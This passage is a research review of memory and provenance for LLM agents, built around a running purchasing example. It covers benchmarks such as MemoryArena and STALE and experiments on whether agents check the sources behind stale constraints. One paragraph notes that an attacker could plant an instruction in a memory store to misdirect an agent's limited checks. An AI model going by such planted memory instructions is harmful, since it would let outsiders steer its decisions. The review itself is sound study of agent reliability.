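| Reason | More text in the same summary: "R2 shows 1 late order in 10; the policy limit is 2" | A linked record with the same text |
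| Status | In force until a later decision names it | Accepted |
| Author | No field | Purchasing agent, with the manager's approval in the text |
| Time | Timestamp | Timestamp |
| Replaces | Identifier of the session 1 decision | Link to the session 1 decision |
| Applies to | A file path, which has no equivalent here | Link to Vendor B |

This gives an agent in session 5 far more than the sentence "Vendor B is an approved supplier". The agent could see which decision is current and compare a new delivery report with the policy limit. However, neither paper describes a step for reopening the decision if a later report corrected R2. PROJECTMEM's warning about outdated memories comes closest, but it checks for changes to a file the entry already cites, and the correction would probably arrive as a new file.

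### MOOSEDev's comparison with Mem0

Adam compared MOOSEDev with Mem0 and with a plain search of the documents, using the documentation of CodeGraph, a third-party developer tool. The graph held 835 records, and Mem0 extracted 553 memories from the same material. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Type of question | MOOSEDev | Mem0 | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything that meets a condition | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
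| Establish that something is absent | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Follow which decision replaced which | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Mem0 had the relevant facts, but its search returns only the highest-ranked entries, so it can't produce a list of 122 items or show that no item exists. When the full answer had only two items, the systems did equally well. MOOSEDev used 78,000 to 167,000 tokens to produce a complete list of 122 items, compared with about 35,000 for a targeted lookup.

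MOOSEDev and Mem0 performed about equally well on ordinary questions about relevant information. MOOSEDev found 82% of the expected content and Mem0 found between 67% and 90%, using a similar number of tokens. Adam concedes that better retrieval alone would probably not justify MOOSEDev.

Adam works for Trivyn, the company that develops MOOSEDev, and the engine behind it is proprietary. He fixed the criteria in advance and published the test code and the transcripts for CodeGraph. But some of the expected answers came from queries in SPARQL, the language agents use to query the graph. A fact missing from the graph could also be missing from those answers, which would inflate the near-perfect scores.

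The tests of reversed decisions are more relevant to Vendor B. Across four real reversals, agents with MOOSEDev gave the current answer in all 40 trials, because the engine excludes superseded records from current guidance. Mem0 matched this result on the one reversal where Adam also tested it, while an agent without memory scored zero. On a reversal where a keyword search over the same records as plain text ranked the old record above the new one, an agent with that text in its prompt gave the current answer in only 1 of 13 trials. A complete history can mislead an agent if nothing removes or marks the retired decisions.

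Adam has also begun a live trial on two of his company's codebases, using 16 reversals whose earlier approach is no longer in the code. Each month, a judge scores how much better an agent answers with the graph than without it. The company will retire the system if it produces fewer than four useful citations of a record per project per month. The first 21 days produced 71 such citations and 38 misses, 35 of them in a project with a thinner commit history. Adam has not yet reported the trial's registered outcome, which is the monthly trend.

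### Reasons that nobody wrote down

PROJECTMEM and MOOSEDev both depend on someone writing a good record. Adam found that unstructured entries worked no better than free text. In one case, a misleading commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a change) put a false reason into both the graph and the answer key.

Guo's tool Rekal, described in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), instead saves the conversations between developers and agents and links each one to the code change it produced. When someone asks why the team chose one design over another, a model gathers the relevant remarks from several sessions and reconstructs the decision, citing the remark and code change behind each claim.

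A second model judged whether the assembled material was enough to answer the question. On developers' questions about a production system of about 50,000 lines, reconstruction scored 0.83 out of 1, whereas single searches scored 0.07 to 0.20. The test had 15 questions per project and one judge, and Guo considers the results only indicative. Reconstruction also depends on the search that precedes it. After a search for four terms, the same model didn't have enough material to answer. An agent that reconstructs the reasons for excluding Vendor B at every request could produce a slightly different account each time.

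### What a trace of tool calls can establish

A decision record contains what someone wrote about a choice, while an execution trace contains what the agent did, including its tool calls and their arguments and results. The W3C's PROV-DM describes such histories with three basic concepts. An entity is an item such as R1 or a memory entry. An activity, such as a tool call, happens over a period of time. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. In session 1, the purchasing agent carried out an activity, the assessment, which used one entity, R1, and generated another, the exclusion.

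Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey whose first author also led the work on PACMI and Tether, extend this vocabulary to LLM agents. They distinguish relations that software can log from those that someone has to infer. Applied to Vendor B, five of their nine relations look like this:

| Relation | Example | How an auditor can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The assessment read R1 | From the log |
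| Generate | The assessment produced the exclusion | From the log |
| Update | R2's figure replaced R1's | From the log if the store keeps versions, otherwise by inference |
| Depend on | Without R1, the agent would have chosen differently | By rerunning the session without R1, or by tracking information flow |
| Support | The delivery figure justifies the exclusion | By judging the content |

An auditor can use an ordinary log to reconstruct which reports the agent opened, which memories the search returned and what the agent ordered, but not to establish whether the order would have been different without the web page. Even a log of every token records only what happened in one run. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend spending the money on the ability to replay runs and on human judgement of the evidence.

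They treat an agent's own account of its reasons as the weakest evidence. The reasons an agent writes into a decision record are such an account, so an auditor would have to test them with a rerun too.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that records every model call, tool call, safety check and delegated task in a tree, so that an operator can trace any stored fact to the step that created it. Brady claims that this makes every decision reconstructable. The log preserves the sequence of events, but by the survey's distinction, an operator would still need a rerun to establish what a decision depended on. The evidence comes from 23 days with one agent and one operator, and Brady calls it illustrative.

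Springdrift also reduces its confidence in stored facts as they age:

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $c_0$ is the initial confidence, $t$ is the age in days and $h$ is the half-life, which is 30 days by default. The confidence of a fact stored at 0.8 falls to 0.2 after 60 days. Confidence in R1's figure would decay at this rate even if the figure were correct, and a wrong figure would keep most of its initial confidence for the first few weeks.

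Wang and colleagues find that provenance for memory remains underdeveloped. They rated seven memory systems, including Mem0, MemGPT and A-MEM. All seven had some support for tracing how entries are written and retrieved, but none had full support for handling conflicts or for checking an entry against its evidence. Only FIDES and NeuroTaint, which were rated together and track influence from outside the memory system, had full support for both. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to action. Wang and colleagues chose and rated the works themselves, without an independent second rater, and the seven systems don't include MemLineage, MemTX or Tether, which address parts of this gap.

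### What an agent may assert

An agent can also misuse a memory by stating it as fact. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a check on what an agent says about itself, its user or the people and organisations they deal with. Each stored item has a role, such as observed event, attributed report, interpretation or unverified retrieval. A new entry that draws on an unverified retrieval can't become an observed event or an attributed report, so the web page's claim could not turn into something the company had said.

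Before the agent may state "We do not order from Vendor B", the software checks that:

- the statement exactly matches a supported claim in the store;
- the evidence for that claim is in date and, if the policy requires it, comes from independent sources;
- the statement mentions any conflict or expiry that affects the claim;
- the recipient is entitled to the information;
- the store hasn't changed since the agent read it, or the policy allows an older version and the statement makes its age clear.

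If nothing in the store supports a claim, the agent may say that it has no record of the claim, but not that the claim is false.

A claim $v$ can have several alternative sets of evidence, $\mathfrak{D}(v)$, and it keeps its support as long as one set survives intact:

$$\mathrm{ValidSupport}(v) \iff \exists D \in \mathfrak{D}(v):\ \mathrm{Satisfies}(D,v) \wedge \forall e \in D:\ \neg\,\mathrm{Revoked}(e)$$

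Like Doyle's truth maintenance system, this rule allows for alternative reasons, which Tether and PACMI can't represent. But the formula mentions revoked evidence and not superseded evidence. If the company records R2 as superseding R1, the result depends on whether the company's policy, applied through $\mathrm{Satisfies}$, rejects superseded evidence.

He and Yu tested their program, without a language model, on 24 cases they had written. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all 5 legitimate ones, including one that kept its support after a source was revoked. A simpler rule based on source labels let 18 of the 19 unsafe statements through. The results show that the program follows its rules, but the test skips the difficult step of identifying claims in ordinary prose. The program also checks statements, not choices, so an agent could correctly say that the exclusion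 no longer has support and still leave Vendor B out of its comparison.

### Whether a record changes the next decision

Most of these studies measured something other than a later decision:

| Study | What it measured | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 835 records | Answers to questions about the records | Not measured |
| Adam, reversals | Whether the agent gave the current answer | Measured as answers, not actions |
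| Malo and Qiu | Logged events, speed of the check, use of `supersedes` | Not measured |
| Guo | Whether the assembled material could answer a question | Not measured |
| Brady | Behaviour during one deployment | Observed, but with no comparison |
| He and Yu | Whether fixed rules released prepared statements | Not measured |

The reversal tests are the best evidence here that records are useful for more than explaining past decisions. The agent without memory always gave the wrong answer, and the agent with current records always gave the right one. A record can therefore supply a decision that the agent couldn't have recovered from the code. But the test question was directly about that decision, whereas the urgent order in session 4 doesn't mention Vendor B.

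Tether's experiment measured the agent's later actions, and the agent published far fewer faulty items when software used the recorded dependencies to withhold unsupported verdicts. MOOSEDev's filter similarly removes retired decisions before the agent sees them. If software leaves these checks to the agent, the record helps only if the agent consults it and checks whether the recorded reasons still hold.

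Even a complete record may not determine the next choice. The session 4 record lifts the exclusion but contains no rule for when the company should prefer Vendor B. In session 5, consistent with that record, one run could order from Vendor B because it is eligible again, and another from Vendor C because it delivers a day sooner. If each run saves its reason, an auditor can explain the difference, but the two runs still made different decisions from the same evidence. To prevent that, the manager would also have to record a rule for choosing between eligible vendors, such as the lowest price among those that can deliver on time.

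## An experiment on whether agents check the sources behind inherited constraints

An agent with hundreds of memory entries can't open the source of each one before every choice, so it has to pick a few. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Kazuki Nakayashiki, August 2026) tests which ones agents pick and what happens when they pick badly. In the study, provenance is "available" if the agent can trace an entry to its source, and "used" only if the agent opens that source before relying on the entry.

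In an earlier study, Nakayashiki found that agents with a limited number of checks mostly inspect the memories behind the plan they already hold. They also checked a memory less often when it stated a constraint than when the same memory contained none. Every constraint in that study was true, so it couldn't show whether skipping the check does any harm. In the August study, the constraint can be out of date.

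### Six memories and two checks

In the main scenario, a language model plays the growth agent of a fictional software company, responsible for winning and keeping customers. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions, each with an identifier, the day it was written and a note that the source is in the archive. The prompt calls these memories "generally reliable". According to one line, promotional pricing brought in 31% more new accounts but lowered renewals by 12 points, and is unsuitable for repeat use. The line's source is a report from day 31 on a discount experiment.

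On day 68, a new analysis replaces that report. It attributes the drop in customer retention to an error in how the first analysis grouped customers, withdraws the warning, and approves discounts as a response to price competition. Nobody updates the memory, which still states the old constraint and links to the day 31 report.

Each run has two turns:

1. On day 76, a competitor has cut its prices, and fewer new customers are completing their set-up. The agent names up to two memories whose sources it wants to see, and one of five actions that it currently intends to take.
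2. On day 79, the agent receives two source records and learns that the competitor has cut its prices again. It can't request any more records and has to choose an action.

If a newer record exists, the archive returns it directly beneath the old one, so an agent that receives the right source also receives the correction.

The experiment varied whether the memory stated the constraint or had neutral text in its place, and whether the archive contained the new analysis. It also varied the checking policy, which determined the two records the agent received:

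| Policy | Records the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Native | The two it asked for |
| Forced-critical | The source of the discount memory, plus the first other source it asked for |
| Forced-noncritical | A random source other than the discount memory's, plus the first source it asked for |

On day 76, the agent can't tell which policy applies or whether a newer record exists, so neither can affect its requests. Nakayashiki ran each of the 12 combinations 25 times with each of six models (three Anthropic Claude models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6), for 1,800 runs in total.

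A program scored the final action by its identifier, without a model as judge. Only promotional pricing counted as correct when the new analysis was on file, and any other action counted as correct when it wasn't. "Correct" therefore means the action matched the current record, so an agent that read the new analysis and had a good reason to do something else would still be marked wrong.

### What agents opened and what they decided

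With the constraint in memory, agents asked for its source in 20.1% of 900 responses. Picking two of the six memories at random would have included that source 33.3% of the time. With the constraint removed, agents asked for the same source in 66.9% of responses, so the constraint made them less likely to check the evidence behind it.

The table shows correct decisions out of 150 when the memory stated the constraint.

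| Policy | Original report still current | New analysis on file |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 149 | 34 |
| Forced-critical | 150 | 145 |
| Forced-noncritical | 146 | 17 |

When agents chose their own checks and the constraint was stale, 116 of 150 decisions followed the memory. Forcing agents to use one of their two checks on the right source raised correct decisions from 34 to 145, a gain of 74.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 68.0 to 80.0).

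The agents had little trouble with the correction once they saw it. Under the native policy, all 32 that had asked for the source decided correctly, compared with 2 of the 118 that hadn't. If $U$ is the share of agents that miss the source, $a$ the share of correct decisions among those that open it, and $b$ the share among those that don't, the share of wrong decisions is

$$U(1-b) + (1-U)(1-a)$$

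Here $U = 118/150$, $a = 1$ and $b = 2/118$, which gives 116/150, or 77.3%. Because $a$ was already 1, a model could have lowered this figure only by opening the source more often, not by interpreting corrections better.

In the five forced-critical runs that still counted as wrong, the agents acknowledged the correction and chose to simplify onboarding. Their reasons in these runs, and in three similar ones from a replication, included doubt that a discount designed to attract customers would also keep them, and distrust of the re-analysis's convenient timing. The forced-noncritical policy did worse than no intervention partly because of a design flaw that let the random record replace the discount source the agent had asked for in 19 runs.

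While the constraint was true, trusting it worked well, and agents that chose their own checks made 149 correct decisions with it in memory and 118 without it. Removing warnings from memory would therefore also cause errors, and whether agents should trust warnings by default depends on how often those warnings go out of date.

### New wordings, a late supplier and ten more models

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* repeats the comparison several times. The table shows correct decisions when the constraint was stale.

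| Run | Agent chooses both checks | One check forced onto the right source | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| New wordings of the memory | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Procurement, original text | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 |
| Procurement, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |
| Policies in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 80.7 |
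| Ten further models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 |

The procurement scenario closely resembles the Vendor B case. A sourcing agent inherits a memory that a low-cost vendor missed its delivery target in three of four quarters and should not be the sole source for a critical line. A newer review shows 96% and 97% of deliveries on time in the last two quarters. Unlike R1, which was wrong from the start, this vendor's old record was accurate, and the vendor then improved. The agents missed both kinds of change.

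After the original procurement run, Nakayashiki found that the text mistakenly gave the agent 3 days until the supply contract expired, although the earlier text implied 11. Switching to the vendor had taken six weeks. Of the 20 agents that saw the new review and still declined to switch, 17 cited the deadline. Changing only the sentence that gave the deadline raised correct decisions under the forced policy from 130 to 146.

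In the first four runs, each policy ran in its own batch, so a change in a provider's model between batches could have affected the comparison. A later run mixed the order of the policies, which rules this out. It also fixed the control, in which agents receive a random record, so that this record never displaced the source they needed. Agents made 35 correct decisions with the random record and 145 with the right source, so receiving an unrequested record doesn't explain the gain.

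The ten further models came from ten organisations, nine of them new to the study. The forced check helped every model, but by very different amounts. Grok 4.6 missed the source in 12% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3 missed it in all of them. How often a model misses the source also depends on the scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 never opened the discount source in the main run, but it opened the vendor's source in all 25 runs of the corrected procurement test, so the forced check could not improve the result there.

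The score can be misleading. For example, when Llama 4 Maverick hadn't opened the source, it chose the discount in about half of its runs, whether or not the constraint still held. Some of its correct decisions were therefore due to luck and aren't evidence of decision consistency.

### Why agents looked elsewhere

*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a September follow-up, offers a partial explanation for why agents skip the constraint, which the August study doesn't establish. Nakayashiki gave agents a single check and described two plans, one to offer discounts and one to simplify onboarding. A field in the memory named the active plan by a letter. Agents checked the discount memory in 88.0% of runs when the letter stood for the discount plan and in 10.0% when it stood for the onboarding plan.

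The initial analysis estimated this difference at only 7.3 points because it compared the two letters without decoding which plan each stood for. A rerun with the corrected method preregistered gave 81.7 points. The pattern also appeared in 72 scenarios written by language models. In 88.5% of runs where the plan connected to the target memory was inactive, Claude Opus 5 used its check on a memory that supported the active plan, compared with 13.7% for a random choice.

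It is reasonable for an agent to check the grounds for its own plan, but doing so can't reveal that a rejected option has become acceptable. In the August study, no agent with the stale constraint planned on day 76 to use promotional pricing. The discount became attractive only on day 79, after the agents had used their checks. Similarly, a purchasing agent that plans to order from Vendor C has an obvious reason to check Vendor C's price and delivery times, but much less reason to check why the company excluded Vendor B.

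### More checks, visible dates and a one-sentence rule

The simplest remedy is to allow more checks. In a further experiment with the six original models, Nakayashiki varied the number allowed from one to four.

| Checks allowed | Agents that asked for the constraint's source | Expected from random choice | Gain from forcing one check, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
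| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 |

With four checks, agents reached the constraint's source more often than chance would predict, so they don't avoid checking constraints altogether, though they do give them low priority. But four checks cover two thirds of this store, and checking that share would be impractical for a company with thousands of entries.

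Another experiment added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six sources had newer records, but only the one behind the constraint contradicted its memory. The dates did not help agents choose the right source, which they requested in 15.3% of runs with the dates and 19.3% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Instead, requests for another source that had changed rose from 61.3% to 77.3%. Agents can see from a date that something changed, but not whether the change matters to the decision. The instructions may also have weakened the cue, because they said that the archive would return the "original" record.

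Agents did much better with a one-sentence rule telling them to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on an action they are considering. Nakayashiki tested the rule in a store with three such memories, one of them stale. With two checks, the share of agents that asked for the stale memory's source rose from 10.0% to 99.7%, and correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150, a gain of 89.3 percentage points. The rule matched the forced policy without telling agents which memory was stale. A similar sentence that favoured the oldest memories changed nothing.

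The result with two checks makes the rule look more precise than it is. An agent that followed it and chose two of the three constraints at random would check the stale one two-thirds of the time. With a single check, the rule led agents to the right source in 43.7% of runs, compared with 33.3% for a random choice. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. The rule directs agents to constraints, and in this store the stale constraint happened to block the most tempting action. It would not help with a stale price, or with an outdated approval that contains no prohibition.

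The effect of such instructions can also depend heavily on their wording. In the September study, Nakayashiki placed an instruction in the memory store about which record to check first. Claude Opus 5 never checked the record when the instruction gave only its identifier. It checked the record in all 40 runs when the instruction instead described it as one that could invalidate a direction the agent wasn't planning to take, but in only 2 of 40 when the instruction gave both the description and the identifier. Rewording the description to mention a direction "not currently in your plan" reduced the number of runs in which it checked the record from 40 to 7. The three GPT-5.6 models followed the instruction in every run, whether it gave the identifier, the description or both.

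Better compliance with an instruction is not always safer. When the identifier in the instruction pointed to a different record from the one described, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the identifier in all 40 runs and never checked the constraint. An attacker who could plant such an instruction might use it to waste the agent's only check, although the study didn't test an attack. An instruction also doesn't always improve the final decision. When the constraint was outdated, the description raised Opus 5's share of correct decisions by 100 percentage points but lowered Claude Fable 5.1's by 32.

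### How far the results reach

Both scenarios are artificial. The stores hold six memories, and Nakayashiki wrote both the constraints and the corrections that withdraw them. The prompt also encourages agents to trust their memory. Agents have to use their checks three days before the final decision, so the study measures whether they anticipate which source will matter. It doesn't test what they would open if they could check after the second price cut. The purchasing agent might do better in session 4 if it could open R1's current version while comparing vendors.

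The forced policy shows how many wrong decisions a perfect choice of checks could prevent, but it isn't a practical remedy because it relies on the experimenter's knowledge of which source matters. The study's 77.3% figure applies only when a constraint is stale and the agent can make few checks. The study doesn't estimate how often constraints go stale in real stores, so the figure is not a failure rate for deployed agents.

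Nakayashiki is the sole author of the August study, its predecessor and the follow-up, and ran all the replications. Nakayashiki used AI tools to help design the experiments, write the code and review the results. For the first three runs, Nakayashiki timestamped the plan in advance but deposited it in a public registry only afterwards. The plans for the later runs were public before those runs began. The prompts, responses and scores from the August study are public, so other researchers can check the calculations. An independent group would still have to repeat the experiment with its own scenarios.

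### When the store could do the checking

Software could have prevented the failure in both scenarios. The archive recorded which report had replaced which, and the memory linked to the old report. On day 68, a program could have followed that link back from the old report to the memory and withdrawn the memory, as PACMI and Tether do with entries whose reasons have failed. This would not have used any of the agent's checks. The August study deliberately leaves out stores that rewrite their memories whenever a source is replaced.

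This works only if the store learns about the change and can connect it to the right entry. For several common kinds of source, it can't:

| Basis for the entry | Why the store may miss a change |
|---|---|
| A supplier's web page or price list | The supplier can change it without telling the company |
| A report such as R1 | The correction may arrive as a separate document that doesn't name R1 |
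| A conversation with a manager | The manager may change their mind without writing it down |
| A summary that dropped its source | The software has no link to follow |

A program can fetch a web page again before each order, but this extra check uses resources, and there still has to be a way to choose which pages are worth fetching. If the manager changed their mind and nobody recorded it, fetching pages would not reveal the change, so the agent would have to ask the manager.

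Even when the store detects every change, a warning may not be enough. In the experiment with dates, three sources had changed and the agent had two checks. An agent that picked two of those three at random would have found the stale constraint in two thirds of runs, far more often than the agents did. If the store only marks changed sources, the agent still has to choose which ones to check. A store that withholds every affected memory removes that choice, but in this experiment it would also have withheld two memories that were still correct.

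For Vendor B, the company could make the check part of the ordering process. Before the agent compares suppliers, a program would look up all recent delivery reports on each excluded supplier and show them next to the decision. The agent would then see R2 in session 4 even if it had already settled on Vendor C. The extra work would grow with the number of excluded suppliers rather than with the size of the memory store.

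## MemoryArena and STALE: tests of whether memory guides later choices

Showing R2 to the purchasing agent helps only if R2 affects what the agent orders. The best-known memory tests before 2026 didn't measure this effect on actions, because they only asked questions about earlier conversations. Two benchmarks from 2026 test what the agent does next. MemoryArena uses tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, and STALE uses memories that have gone out of date without anyone saying so.

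### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure

In LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025), a system reads a long history of conversations and then answers questions about it. Some of LongMemEval's 500 questions are about facts that changed during those conversations. In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that neither test includes actions with consequences, so a system that scores well may not do as well when it has to act.

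A recall question such as "Which vendor did we stop ordering from, and why?" also specifies what the system should look for, while the urgent order in session 4 contains no such hint.

### How MemoryArena links its tasks

MemoryArena (February 2026) contains 701 tasks with an average of about seven subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session, and the memory starts empty.

| Task type | Tasks | What each session adds | What the agent needs from earlier sessions |
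|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled shopping | 150 | One of six products to buy | Earlier purchases, because the products must be compatible |
| Group travel | 270 | One more traveller's itinerary | Other travellers' plans, which the new traveller wants to share or compare with |
| Progressive web search | 221 | One more condition on the answer | All the earlier conditions and findings |
| Formal reasoning | 60 | One more step of an argument from a maths or physics paper | Results the agent has already derived |

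In one shopping task, the agent buys a television in the first session and a compact Sony soundbar in the second. In the third, it needs a wall mount. The instructions specify that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount, which swings out from the wall, not a low-profile one, but they don't identify the soundbar the agent bought.

An agent with the full history in its prompt saw that the soundbar was compact and bought an articulating mount. Another agent retrieved its memories with BM25, a standard keyword search, which returned the available mounts and the compatibility rules but not the soundbar purchase. This agent recognised that it didn't know which soundbar it had, then bought a low-profile mount because it fitted the television.

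A second search for "soundbar" might have prevented the mistake, but He and colleagues retrieved memories only once, at the start of each subtask, to reduce costs. MemoryArena also allows retrieval before every action, which would suit an agent that discovers partway through a subtask that it is missing information.

### What the agents scored

He et al. tested one small OpenAI model with either its full history in the prompt or one of nine external memory or search systems. They call the model GPT-5-mini in the text and GPT-5.1-mini in the results. The table gives the share of tasks the model solved with some of these set-ups.

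| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Letta (formerly MemGPT) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Mem0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| BM25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Similarity search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The zeros partly reflect strict scoring. A shopping task counts as solved only if all six products are right. With its full history, the model chose 58% of products correctly. If each choice were independent, it would complete

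$$0.58^6 \approx 0.04$$

or about 4% of the bundles, even without any special difficulty in remembering. With Mem0, it chose 45% of products correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its full history, chose 79% correctly and completed 12% of the bundles.

The web search scores count only the final answer, and the last session's prompt repeats the whole original question. With BM25, the model got 28% of the final answers right but only 9% of the subtasks, so a correct final answer doesn't show that the model built on correct earlier answers. External memory may still have helped by keeping the prompt short, since the record of a search task averages more than 120,000 tokens.

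He and colleagues also approximated a perfect memory by giving agents the correct results of all previous subtasks and short notes on how to proceed. Success rose by 16 percentage points in maths, by 5 in travel and web search, and by less than 2 in shopping. Agents still failed most tasks, so better storage and retrieval alone would not have solved them. Even with the full history in the prompt, agents planning travel met 48% of the constraints that depended on no earlier choice, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four dependencies.

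The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, met 89% of the travel constraints with its full history but completed no trips. It completed 13% of the shopping bundles.

He and colleagues say that agents with such low scores come close to the maximum on LoCoMo, but their paper reports no LoCoMo scores of its own. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Mem0 answered 48% of LoCoMo questions correctly with Qwen3.5-9B and 46% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best result for any set-up was 61%. LoCoMo scores are therefore not near the maximum with every model and grader, and the contrast with MemoryArena may be smaller than He and colleagues suggest.

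MemoryArena also tests only half of decision consistency, because following an earlier choice is always correct. The soundbar purchase and earlier travellers' plans stay fixed, and nothing like R2 ever arrives to change them.

### STALE: changes that nobody announces

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test the other half. In each of their 400 scenarios, a user says something that an assistant would reasonably remember, and a later remark makes it untrue without contradicting it. They write the condition as

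$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

Here $v_o(a)$ is the old value of an attribute $a$, such as how the user gets to work. The new message $m_n$, combined with general knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, implies that this value no longer holds, but no message may say so directly.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change to one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, which rules out cycling for now.

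Language models wrote the scenarios, and at least one member of the research team reviewed each of them. Chao and colleagues then placed the two remarks in a history of 50 sessions, about 150,000 tokens long, and filled the rest with unrelated conversations from LongMemEval. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200:

| What the question tests | Example for the cyclist | What the assistant should do |
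|---|---|---|
| Recognising an outdated memory | Does the user still cycle to work? | Say that this may no longer be true |
| Resisting a false premise | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan their bike maintenance? | Challenge the premise or mention the injury |
| Applying the change | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggest a way to travel that suits a broken leg |

The scores below are percentages, averaged over the two kinds of change.

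| System | Recognising | Resisting | Applying | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

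Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but it often accepted the same memory when the question took it for granted. Knock-on changes were harder than direct ones for nearly every system. The test could have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, because that model wrote the questions and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers. However, the grades matched human judgements on 95.8% of 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

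Retrieval wasn't the main obstacle for LightMem, another memory system. It retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but 99% of its answers in those cases were wrong. In one case, it correctly said that the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but when a question assumed that the user still lived in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle neighbourhoods.

The exclusion of Vendor B is a knock-on case because R2 corrects the delivery figure without mentioning the decision that depended on it. A manager who hasn't read R2 might ask, "Since Vendor B is excluded, who else can deliver by Friday?" An agent could retrieve both R2 and the exclusion but still accept the manager's premise and offer only Vendor C.

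### Settling conflicts when writing

CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own method, resolves the conflict when the new remark arrives instead of leaving it to the model that answers later. It files each memory under a fixed set of topics, such as health, location and transport. When a remark changes one topic, it also looks for old memories under related topics. A language model then decides whether each one still holds, has a replacement or is no longer safe to rely on. When answering a question, the model may use only memories that still hold as current facts.

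This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain in recognising outdated memories and resisting false premises. Questions that required applying the change remained difficult. CUPMem passed 32% of them after direct changes and 43% after knock-on changes, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. The grader was somewhat too strict on these questions, rejecting 7 of the 42 answers that human checkers accepted, but correcting for this would not close the gap. Withdrawing an old memory evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose well without it.

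Chao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and CUPMem, whose topics cover the same areas of everyday life as the benchmark's scenarios. They built the topic list separately and fixed it before testing, but a purchasing department would need a different list.

STALE also has no scenarios in which the old memory remains valid, so a system that discards old memories too readily could score well. A purchasing agent that behaved this way might drop a justified exclusion after any vaguely related news.

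### Failures with all the evidence in the prompt

In an August 2026 study, Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval that puts every session needed for the answer into the prompt, so retrieval cannot fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o, both classified 16 of these failures as "state drift", meaning the model had the relevant fact but used an outdated or incomplete version of it. In the other 20, the model answered ten questions it should have declined, gave nine answers in the wrong form, and made one reasoning error.

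Not all of the 16 cases involve outdated memories. In Fan and colleagues' example, a user has three fish tanks but mentions one only once, in passing. Asked how many tanks the user has, the model answers two. It leaves out the least prominent tank, even though no newer fact had replaced an older one. Only 2 of the 8 failures on questions about updated facts counted as drift, compared with 10 of 14 on questions that combine several sessions.

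The labels are also uncertain. The two judges agreed only modestly about which failures were drift (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.37). On 12 deliberately difficult cases from several benchmarks, the automatic judge found drift in six, while one human annotator found it in one and another in three. The experiment shows that a model can have all the evidence and still answer incorrectly, but the count of 16 cases is uncertain and amounts to only about 5% of all the questions.

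Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to study outdated information more directly. It has 322 questions about shopping, personal finance and research projects. For each question, a program calculates the correct answer from the sequence of changes, along with the wrong answer a careless reader would give. With the full history in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave the predicted wrong answer to 64.0%. The questions are designed to provoke these errors, so the figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary work.

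Unlike STALE, StateMemBench includes cases where the old value still holds and a system that updates too readily would drop it. Fan and colleagues' memory system, StateMem, flags stored facts for recalculation when something they depend on changes. It answered 36.3% of all questions correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the longer conversations, however, following these dependencies lowered its score by 12.5 points on cases where the old value was still right.

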